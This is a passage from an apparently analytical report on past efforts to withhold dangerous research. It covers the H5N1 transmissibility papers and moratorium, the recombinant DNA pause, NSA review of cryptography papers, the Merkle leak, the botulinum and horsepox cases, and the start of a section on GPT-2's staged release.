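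Some members had needed persuading. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall disliked the idea of cutting material from a scientific paper and changed his mind only when the evidence convinced him that others could repeat the work too easily. The public-health researcher Michael Osterholm stressed that nobody could take the papers back once they were published.

The board's chair, Paul Keim, told reporters that the details would get out eventually, as those of nuclear bombs had, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). He hoped that developers of vaccines and drugs would get a head start in the meantime. By that reasoning, the board's plan could have succeeded even if the secret had lasted only a few years.

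### Consent with conditions

The advice was not binding, because US officials had no power over a journal's decisions. The same department had earlier tried and failed to discourage a journal from publishing a worrying paper, but this time everyone cooperated to some extent.

Albert Osterhaus, a member of Fouchier's team, said the group had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. The University of Wisconsin said it would work with *Nature* on a version that satisfied the board. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, also wanted researchers to have access. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that in early January both editors were still waiting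 to see how this would work before deciding. By February the journals were on track to print partial versions in March, according to *US journal editor backs change to bird flu policy* (2012).

Fouchier and colleagues wrote in *Science* that month that they disagreed with the recommendation but had respected it. They warned that new research, an outbreak or political sensitivities might require a change of course. Their position is close to the principle of conformity that Bostrom and colleagues propose. But the researchers and editors had agreed to withhold the details from the public on the understanding that flu scientists would still get them, and the government would lose their consent if it could not arrange that.

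While reviewing the two papers, the board learned that other researchers were close to publishing work on H5N1 transmissibility. Its members therefore discussed a voluntary moratorium on openly communicating any such results until scientists and governments had agreed what to do.

### A pause on the experiments

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on certain experiments, which did not require anyone to withhold results. It covered work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals, and any experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets.

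According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, Keim promoted the idea of a pause with Fouchier and Kawaoka, and they modelled it partly on the 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA research. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which both funded or carried out this kind of H5N1 research, said they would observe the pause too.

The signatories did not concede that their work was dangerous. Their announcement, reproduced in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), attributes the controversy to "a perceived fear" that the viruses might escape, and says the experiments had minimised that risk. They wanted time to explain the benefits and for governments to discuss the matter. At this stage they were giving up two months of laboratory work, a small sacrifice if it helped prevent permanent restrictions.

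### Geneva, and a second vote

On 16 and 17 February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the two lead researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and the shortened manuscripts under tight security. They agreed that publishing shortened versions of these papers was not workable, and the group preferred full publication after an effort to explain the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. They also extended the pause.

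The participants were less united than the meeting's report might suggest. According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, a WHO official said the group had reached consensus on every major point except full publication, which Keim and Anthony Fauci, the head of the NIH institute that had funded the work, did not support. Most of the participants were academic flu researchers, who were well placed to judge whether the data would help their field but less so to judge what a hostile government or a terrorist might do with them.

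The researchers also told the meeting that their viruses were not necessarily lethal to ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone. NIH asked for revised manuscripts and called the board back for 29 and 30 March. The revisions clarified the benefits of the research and explained the safety precautions. Board members had two hours to read them in silence, heard presentations, and reportedly questioned Fouchier for another two hours.

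The members present voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning of both camps on Fouchier's paper:

| Question | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Could the paper help someone do harm in the near term? | Apparently not | Yes, directly |
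| Did the virus combine airborne spread with high virulence? | Apparently not | Apparently yes |
| Would the data help to track the virus in nature? | Perhaps, after more research | Perhaps, but probably not soon |

Their disagreement was partly factual, over how dangerous the virus was to the ferrets. David Relman, who voted against, said he had seen no new data suggesting it was less virulent than its natural parent. Keim said even the twelve in the majority were uneasy about the uncertainty. The majority still accepted the principle of withholding, since they said the paper should not contain any additional information that would allow someone to build a virus with both properties.

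The March vote partly reflected a change in the members' options. In November they had chosen to share the details selectively. By March, Francis Collins, the director of NIH, had told them that legal obstacles made it impossible to set up such a system quickly, so they had to choose between full publication and none. A member who liked selective sharing best, full publication second and suppression least would have changed their vote without changing their view of the risk. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access.

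Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained about the process in a letter that reached the press. According to Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, he wrote that the organisers had designed the agenda to produce the result it did. He argued that too many of the invited experts did such research themselves, and that nobody from the front line of flu surveillance was there to say whether the data would be useful. He called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever attended. He also said that Fouchier had mentioned a further result at the meeting, which would raise the same problems when he published it. The NIH official in charge disagreed with his complaints.

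NIH had funded the papers and some of the board members. Michael Imperiale, who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that the thought of biting the hand that fed him had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation preposterous.

Even a board whose members had no stake in the outcome would tend towards publication over time. Officials can ask it to reconsider a refusal, as NIH did within four months, but nobody can reverse a decision to publish once the paper is in print.

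The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, according to the National Academies. The papers appeared a little over five months and about seven months after the board's first recommendation. The board must have delayed them by less than that, because ordinary scientific review would have taken some time anyway. *Nature* had not yet accepted Kawaoka's paper in December, partly because it was waiting for the board.

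### Why selective sharing failed

Szilard's 1939 plan relied on laboratories in four countries exchanging manuscripts privately. The H5N1 plan required sharing the details with far more people. Fouchier and colleagues listed 16 countries and territories where the virus had recently infected people or animals, including China, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and Vietnam, and argued that the health services of all of them needed the details. They argued that international reference laboratories, companies developing vaccines, drugs and tests, and research groups that might otherwise create a similar virus by accident needed them too. Because they opposed secrecy, they had an interest in naming many recipients. But it is hard to see which of these groups could have been left out without weakening the public-health case for sharing the details at all, and so many people would probably not have kept them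 secret for long.

Export law made this harder, which few of those involved seem to have foreseen. Many countries require a licence to export technology that could help make weapons, including technical information. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while the researchers share it openly. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that both groups lost the exemption by agreeing to limit who could read their papers. They could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues abroad. Even the foreign experts at the board's March meeting could read the manuscripts only under special licences from the American and Dutch governments, and only on paper copies that they had to return.

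Collins also warned the board that other countries' freedom-of-information laws could force officials there to release what they received.

Diplomacy was another obstacle to restricting the papers. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had adopted a framework under which countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive vaccines and other benefits in return. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, were likely to see restricting a paper as breaking that agreement. If they stopped sending samples, the world would lose some of its early warning of a natural pandemic.

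Kenneth Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to take the job. Keim had said in January that working out how to distribute them was not the board's job. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need a way to give such information to a limited group of vetted users. He says his team told the board this, to no effect.

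Even a perfect distribution system would have protected only part of the secret. Fouchier had given his partial account in Malta, and the board wanted the main conclusion published. Some participants in Geneva thought knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts without much difficulty, because neither group had used novel methods.

The Geneva group rejected selective sharing for these two papers and in the very short term, but said that such a system might be useful later. Both the majority and the minority on the US board urged the government to build one. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013), written for members of Congress, suggests that enough federal money might overcome the obstacles, since the government already vets scientists who handle certain dangerous pathogens. The episode is therefore good evidence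 that nobody can improvise such a system in a few months for two papers that are already finished, but weaker evidence that nobody could build one in advance.

### The arguments about publishing

Supporters of full publication expected it to help laboratories watch wild viruses for worrying changes and help developers test vaccines and drugs against more relevant strains. They thought it might also lead governments that had treated poultry outbreaks as a farming problem to take them more seriously. Fouchier and colleagues added that animal viruses had killed many millions of people in outbreaks that involved no terrorists. On this view, a natural pandemic was the larger threat, and withholding the data would weaken defences against it.

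The board at first held that the general conclusion could be published without the details. Its members thought that the potential harm was unusually great, and that the conclusion alone was enough to prompt governments to prepare. The six who dissented in March also doubted that the details would have practical benefits. They argued that the virus might evolve differently in nature than it had in the laboratory, and that watching for the laboratory changes could distract people from the ones that mattered. They also argued that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

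Both sides relied on the claim that the work was easy to repeat. Casadevall took it as a reason not to publish a recipe, while Fouchier argued that leaving the recipe out would achieve little, since other virologists could see how to proceed. Both could be right, because withholding a method does little to stop an expert group with a good laboratory but may stop people who could follow instructions they could not have written. The Congressional Research Service notes that published details could help such people, although they would still need considerable skill. The disagreement therefore depended partly on which kind of attacker people expected, and nobody had much evidence about that.

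It also depended on how much risk people would accept. Fouchier and colleagues thought that security experts tended to tolerate almost no risk, while infectious disease specialists would accept a little more for a large health benefit. They considered consensus between the two groups virtually impossible. The Congressional Research Service similarly points out that there was no accepted method for estimating the probabilities, so competent analysts could reach different conclusions. The unilateralist's curse is worst in contested cases like this one.

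A third group thought the argument about publication came too late. Some critics feared a laboratory accident more than terrorism, and withholding a paper would not prevent one. Laura Kahn, a security expert at Princeton, said the time to act was when scientists applied for funding. Relman, a board member, complained that the board was having the discussion at "the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

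### The Dutch export licence

The board's reversal allowed Kawaoka to publish, but Fouchier still could not because the Dutch government had not lifted its export controls. According to the website The Trench, the government saw these controls as the only way to assess how someone might misuse the paper. EU rules required them for applied research in the life sciences but exempted basic research. Fouchier and his lawyers thought his work was clearly basic research.

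In April Fouchier told American reporters that he had not yet sent *Science* his revised manuscript because of the Dutch export controls. Once he submitted it, he said, the journal would have a constitutional right to print it, so the Dutch government had to act before then. On 17 April he said that he would submit without applying for a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence before the end of the month. Without one, he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 for submitting the manuscript.

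His hospital then took the government to court over the principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to demand a licence. Fouchier said the ruling would apply across the EU and that hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens would need permits, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the decision, holding that the lower court should not have ruled on the case, according to slides on the Dutch debate published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. The annulment removed the precedent but did not settle whether work like Fouchier's needs a licence.

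### A joint decision, not a defector

Fouchier's threat in April to defy the Dutch government was the closest the episode came to a defection, but it was not one, because his silence was no longer voluntary. The board whose advice he had agreed to follow had already withdrawn its objection, and he now faced a criminal penalty if he broke his silence.

Before March, either research group could have put its full paper online, and either journal could have printed the one it had, but none of the four did. Dozens of board members, advisers, officials and WHO participants had also read the manuscripts. Somebody leaked Osterholm's letter to the press within days, but none of the accounts of the affair mentions a leak of the papers.

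The parties avoided the unilateralist's curse by letting a common adviser decide. They had good reasons to cooperate. NIH paid for the research, both journals depended on the trust of scientists and governments, and refusing might have led to the legislation that biologists had spent ten years trying to avoid. There were also very few parties to coordinate. Breit's committee of 1940 had relied on a similar arrangement among journal editors, though it dealt with far more papers and the war encouraged compliance.

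The Geneva meeting, the board and the US government ended the withholding through a series of joint decisions. They acted partly on new information about the viruses and partly because the compromise everyone had accepted turned out to be impossible to carry out. A working system for sharing the details might have changed the outcome, but the penalties and promises that might restrain a defector would not have.

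Even so, the final decision was not necessarily right, because a single adviser can also be wrong. If Osterholm was right about the March meeting, any error the board made came from hearing too few independent views.

An independent assessment commissioned by *Nature* recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The journal's editors then decided that in future they would not consider cutting key details from a paper or restricting them to selected readers. *Science* disagreed and supported an international system for sharing such details with those who needed them. A board that made the same request today could not count on both journals to cooperate again.

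### The pause that outlasted the secret

The moratorium on experiments was still in place in October 2012, months after the two papers that had caused it were published. That month, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had now met the conditions for safe work. Others disagreed in the same journal, according to Medical Xpress' *Research on enhanced transmissibility in H5N1 influenza* (2012). Fauci thought that the benefits outweighed the risks, but that scientists had not yet done enough to involve the public. Marc Lipsitch and Barry Bloom of Harvard wanted much stricter safety rules before the work resumed.

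The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013, a year and three days after announcing it. In a letter quoted in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, they wrote that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". Work was to resume only in countries with clear rules. The United States, the largest funder of flu research, was not yet one of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*.

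A pause planned for 60 days therefore lasted about six times as long, and there is no report that a signatory broke it. This is surprising, because giving up experiments is a bigger sacrifice for a scientist than delaying a paper. Several things probably helped. The main American funders also observed the pause, so a researcher who wanted to continue might have had no funding. Few laboratories could do the work safely. Scientists who stopped were not falling behind rivals who had also stopped, and anyone who cheated would have revealed it on trying to publish. Most importantly, a pause does not require a way to give information to some people and hide it from others, which is where the plan for the papers failed.

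The moratorium was still a promise by 39 people to pause a narrow kind of experiment. It did not bind laboratories that had not signed, and it ended when the leading signatories wanted to resume the experiments.

### The rules since 2012

The US government moved the main decision from whether to publish research to whether to fund it. On the first day of the board's March 2012 meeting, it released a policy requiring agencies to check the research they funded against a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of worrying experiment. NIH looked at 785 projects and singled out ten, seven of them on influenza. In February 2013 the health department added a stricter framework for research that could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Officials above the funding agency had to approve each proposal, which also had to meet seven conditions (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United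 States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). One condition was that the researchers expected to share the results broadly, so the department was not supposed to fund work whose results would be too dangerous to publish.

Accidents at government laboratories led the White House in October 2014 to stop funding some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The government introduced new review rules in 2017 and a broader policy in May 2024 that covered all pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Epstein points out that the 2024 policy, like its predecessors, applied only to federally funded research. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded research of this kind if officials considered it dangerous, and gave them 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Researchers in the Netherlands remain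 subject to EU export controls. The EU replaced the underlying regulation in 2021 but kept the exemption for basic scientific research that Fouchier had claimed.

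## Comparison cases from biology and cryptography

The flu researchers who paused their experiments in 2012 partly copied the molecular biologists who had stopped work by agreement in 1974. Four cases give some idea of whether fission and H5N1 are typical: the 1974 moratorium, the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, a 2013 report on botulinum toxin and a horsepox experiment published in 2018.

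### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was making recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, with genes from a tumour virus. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Berg could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he put off the next step.

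Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues moved faster, and by the summer of 1973 they had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Several scientists at a conference that year asked the president of the National Academy of Sciences to respond, and he turned to Berg. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues then wrote an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which *Science* printed on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards.

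Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven people who signed the 1974 letter asking scientists to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments. The people furthest ahead were asking everyone else to stop, even though they had the most to lose by stopping. Fermi, by contrast, had not signed the 1939 request asking physicists in Paris to withhold their fission results.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". This is hard to verify because nobody inspected laboratories, and the claim comes from an admiring account of Berg's career. But as with the flu pause, anyone who broke the moratorium would have exposed themselves by publishing.

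Nobody counted how many laboratories could have done the experiments. About 150 scientists attended the February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, that ended the moratorium, so the field was probably much larger than the handful of groups that worked on fission in early 1939. The participants decided, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health issued these in July 1976, assigning each kind of experiment a level of containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and exit showers. Legislators proposed controls, but none became law. The institutes funded the vast majority of the work and could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing funding. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal.

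The moratorium therefore lasted about seven months and ended by joint decision, as the withholding of the H5N1 papers did. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because the experiments had not been done and there were no results to leak. The scientists' letter opened by describing recent advances, and *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) lists reviewing scientific progress among the purposes of the 1975 meeting. Caution was also partly self-interest, since the researchers themselves were the first people at risk, whereas a physicist who published a neutron count in 1939 faced no such danger in the laboratory.

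### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, did involve keeping results out of print. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government and protects the government's own. When university researchers began publishing powerful new encryption methods in the 1970s, the agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or discover that their existing codes were weak. It also expected to keep some American code equipment in use for decades, so a new result could make machines already in service less secure.

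The first attempts to control cryptography research relied on legal threats. In 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its symposium might break arms export law. The agency's director later said that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them. In 1978 the US patent office ordered George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It withdrew the order that June after protests. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts both episodes and the compromise that followed.

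In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group, which included academics and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review because its members had no security clearances, so they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, and because they thought researchers would cooperate more readily if they had a choice. They recommended that authors send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, cuts or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to comply, even after an appeal.

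Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. The fission secrecy of 1940 had begun as voluntary and become compulsory, but the cryptography scheme was still voluntary nine years later.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how these were resolved. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman put the approval rate at about 93 per cent (Markoff 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*).

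This is a good record, but authors rarely had to give up much under the scheme. With a chance of approval above 90 per cent, they risked little by submitting a paper. The figures also leave out anyone who never submitted, and Markoff notes that some mathematicians refused on principle. If authors with the most sensitive results were the least likely to submit, the approval rate would understate the conflict over the scheme.

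Wallerstein doubted that the NSA's review of cryptography papers would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject as well as the authors did. The agency itself worried that a "blockbuster" result might become public before anyone could object, because authors sent their papers to journals and to the NSA at the same time.

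### The paper that John Gilmore posted

Seven years later a paper got out in much the same way, through colleagues rather than a journal. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had designed a way to encrypt data quickly using ordinary software. The existing US standard was made for special hardware and ran slowly without it. Parts of Merkle's work were already known, because a Stanford computer user had sent an abstract of his talk on the subject to a mailing list in March 1989 (morgan, 1989, *Faster encryption method?*).

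Merkle, with Xerox's permission, gave a draft paper to a few colleagues for comment. Xerox also showed it to the government when applying for a licence to export a program. Company executives told Markoff that the NSA had asked them not to publish, while an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper. Xerox deferred publication.

One of the colleagues, unhappy that the agency had apparently restricted the paper, gave a copy to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant in San Francisco. On 13 July, Gilmore offered printed copies for $10 in a post on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups (*Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore 1989). He argued that anything on general sale counted as published and was therefore exempt from export controls. About twenty minutes later he posted the full text, which went to more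 than 8,000 sites.

Gilmore wrote that fast encryption would protect people's privacy and make computer viruses harder to write. He also said that the NSA had threatened to take its business away from Xerox. Merkle replied the same day that the agency had never suggested this, that he fully supported Xerox's decision, and that he wished Gilmore had not sent out the draft. He asked people to stop distributing it but could no longer make them stop. Xerox chose not to sue. Gilmore's only penalty seems to have been disapproval. Dennis Ritchie, a prominent computer scientist, complained that everyone was discussing the NSA instead of the injury to Merkle.

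This was a leak, because neither the colleague nor Gilmore had authority to publish. It also resembles the unilateralist's curse, since Gilmore could act without anyone's agreement and believed he was serving the public good. Only Merkle and Xerox had a say in the official decision, but anyone with a copy of the draft could publish it regardless. According to Gilmore, Xerox had distributed the draft for several months without conditions before the NSA heard of it. A scheme that asks authors to submit their papers can't stop readers who already have copies from publishing them.

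The H5N1 manuscripts apparently never leaked. Their readers knew from the start that the material was sensitive, whereas Merkle's colleagues had received an ordinary draft that became sensitive later.

### The botulinum toxin report of 2013

Botulinum toxin is the poison that causes botulism. In October 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was the first new type in more than 40 years. They had found it in a sample from a sick baby, who survived. They thought no existing antitoxin worked against it, so they left its genetic sequence out of their two papers.

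The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to make such sequences public, but it waived the rule. In *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no earlier case in which a life science journal had published a paper with parts removed for security reasons. Several of them were well placed to know, having sat on the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers.

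Accounts differ on whose idea it was to withhold the new botulinum toxin's genetic sequence. GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that the senior scientist, Stephen Arnon, asked for the omission and the editors agreed. An editorial in the journal, quoted in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, said the authors had consulted several federal agencies and received approval to publish without the sequence until countermeasures existed. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that Arnon told a newspaper the federal government's recommendations "were clear on the potential risks". But Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, denied that there had been any recommendation to withhold the sequence or any condition on publication. Both men could be right if officials described the risk and left the choice to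 the authors.

The secret was easy to keep because only one laboratory had the bacterium. A rival, however clever or hard-working, could not have repeated the discovery without another patient with the same rare strain. Because a single laboratory withheld the information, with a journal's consent, this was not strictly a case of collective withholding.

Other laboratories eventually received samples. Within about two years of the first report, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin had found the toxin less of a threat than the California researchers had described, because an existing antitoxin neutralised it, according to CIDRAP. The reason for withholding disappeared, an outcome that does not quite fit any of the five endings. New evidence had also weakened the reason for withholding in the H5N1 case, though to a lesser degree.

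Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that the secrecy may have increased the risk. Restricting access to the toxin and its sequence also limited who could test antitoxins or develop new ones. If the toxin had been as dangerous as feared, the delay could have cost lives in an outbreak. It turned out to be less dangerous, and the secrecy prolonged the worry unnecessarily.

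Withholding also gives the discoverers a head start over their competitors, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the motive is caution or rivalry. Lewis and colleagues quote a 2016 commentary on the case by Paul Keim, who had chaired the H5N1 board. Keim wrote that it is unethical to impede competitors from personal, professional or commercial motives. British physicists had suspected Szilard of a commercial motive in 1935.

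### The horsepox synthesis

David Evans's team at the University of Alberta, which made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA in 2016, did not withhold anything. Horsepox is not a significant human disease, but it is related to smallpox, which killed vast numbers of people before vaccination wiped it out. The American company Tonix paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. According to KPBS (2018), Tonix executive Seth Lederman pointed to historical writings about Edward Jenner's original smallpox vaccine as a reason for wanting horsepox.

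The horsepox paper came out in *PLOS ONE* on 19 January 2018. Critics feared that it would make it easier to recreate smallpox. A month later Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that should not be done. If 100 scientists decide independently and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent.

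For the curse to explain what happened, other scientists must have been able to do the work and declined because they thought it too dangerous. That is plausible but hard to document, since people seldom announce experiments they decided against. Others may simply have lacked the money or seen no use for the virus. The work must also have done more harm than good on balance, and the experts disagreed about that:

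- Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the possible harm outweighed the claimed benefits.
- Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker.
- DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, took a more moderate view and stressed how hard it is to forecast the effects of any one discovery.
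- Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, thought the paper made no major difference to the likelihood of smallpox returning. Thiel had handled the paper as its academic editor, so he was defending his own decision too.

Noyce and Evans defended their work in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They wrote that skilled scientists did not need their paper, because the relevant knowledge was already in print, and that unskilled people could not use it. They also denied acting without oversight. They had told the World Health Organization of their interest, obtained approval from their institution and taken legal advice, and four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at their request. They thought attempts to oppose technological advances had always failed, so governments should control dangerous viruses rather than the methods for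 making them.

Evans's strongest argument is his claim about oversight. Unlike the scientists in the basic model, he did not rely on his own judgement alone. But he chose which agencies to ask, and all four belonged to one government. A smallpox outbreak would spread beyond Canada, yet no international body had the power to refuse permission. His argument that the method was already known resembles Fouchier's in 2012, and neither accounts for people who could follow a method but not devise one.

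The journals also made separate decisions. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Those rejections may not have been about safety, since good journals reject most of what they receive. But even journals that do screen for danger offer little protection if an author can try them in turn. If each has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting a harmful paper, and they judge independently, an author who tries up to three will get it published about half the time. Breit avoided this problem in 1940 by using a single committee.

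There was no agreement to withhold the work, so nobody could defect from one or refuse to join it, though Evans comes closest to a holdout. The debate may have done some of the damage, because media coverage spelled out the implications for people who would never have read the paper, as Esvelt (2018) points out in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*. Attention then faded. According to Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, hardly anyone seemed to notice when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised another relative of smallpox. But the episode did lead the US government and the companies that sell synthetic DNA to consider tighter screening of orders, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts. Such screening is one of the later stages that Armstrong thinks can catch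 a unilateral mistake.

### The historical cases side by side

The table treats Merkle's paper separately from the review scheme, because the two ended so differently.

| Case | Parties able to release | Agreement | Gatekeeper | How long it held | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two groups, with others close | Partial; Paris refused | None covering everyone | About two weeks | Holdout, after independent discovery |
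| Fission, from 1940 | Most US nuclear physicists | Yes, within one country | Breit's committee | Up to about two years | None; state secrecy took over |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Unknown, probably dozens | Yes, to pause experiments | None at first; later the main funder | About seven months | Joint decision |
| Cryptography review, 1980s | A few dozen researchers | Yes, to submit papers; not binding | NSA | Still running in 1989 | None by 1989 |
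| Merkle's paper, 1989 | Merkle, Xerox and everyone with a draft | None known with the readers | Xerox | Months at most | Leak |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Two groups, two journals and dozens of readers | Yes, with conditions | US advisory board | Five to seven months | Joint decision |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | One laboratory | Between authors and journal | The authors and editors | About two years | None; the reason disappeared |
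| Horsepox, 2018 | Unknown | None | Each journal separately | Never withheld | Nearest to a holdout |

Five of the cases involved some agreement among independent parties, and no party is known to have broken one, so the collapse of 1939 does not look typical of what happens once people have agreed. But five cases is a very small sample. Even if it were random, a true defection rate of 45 per cent would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no defections.

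These cases are not a random sample either. Almost all come from the United States, and every one left a public record. Lewis and colleagues mention stories that circulated after an Australian team published a worrying result about mousepox in 2001. In these stories, other researchers had also got alarming, unexpected results, but destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, any table of known cases will omit these successful examples of withholding.

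Restraint that lasted usually had a single gatekeeper or a dominant funder, while fission in 1939, Merkle's paper and horsepox had neither with the power to bind everyone. This fits the theory that restraint lasts mainly when the decision is taken away from individuals. But the successful cases also tended to involve a short delay, a war, or very little sacrifice, and eight cases are too few to tell which of these factors made the difference. Anyone who looks for a pattern after seeing the outcomes will also probably find one.

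The cases are more useful for testing sweeping claims, which a single counterexample can refute. The 1974 moratorium and the H5N1 papers show that competitive scientists can hold back for months in peacetime without a law requiring it. Merkle's paper shows that a field can lose control of a document in a morning, even after years of good cooperation.

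## AI models withheld between 2019 and 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, several AI companies withheld the weights of models they thought people might misuse. Anyone can now download far more capable models than these, so the cases are only of historical interest. They are still the earliest record of companies withholding a working model, which anyone who copies it can use immediately.

### GPT-2's release in stages

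On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given a few opening lines, it could continue for a page or more, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. On familiar subjects, about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam.

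OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to talk. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis by Shevlane that draws on interviews with many of those involved, found that the decision was also partly symbolic. A senior OpenAI employee wanted researchers to get used to holding things back before models became truly dangerous. Staff had also noticed a January post in which Google researchers listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar design, and they expected Google to publish as normal.

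Many researchers were unimpressed, since GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of earlier models. One joked that a slight improvement on a standard test had made the model dangerous. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly warn of a new danger without also claiming a new capability, so its rivals tend to treat the warning as publicity.

In May OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-2 in stages:

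| Date in 2019 | Weights in the released version | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

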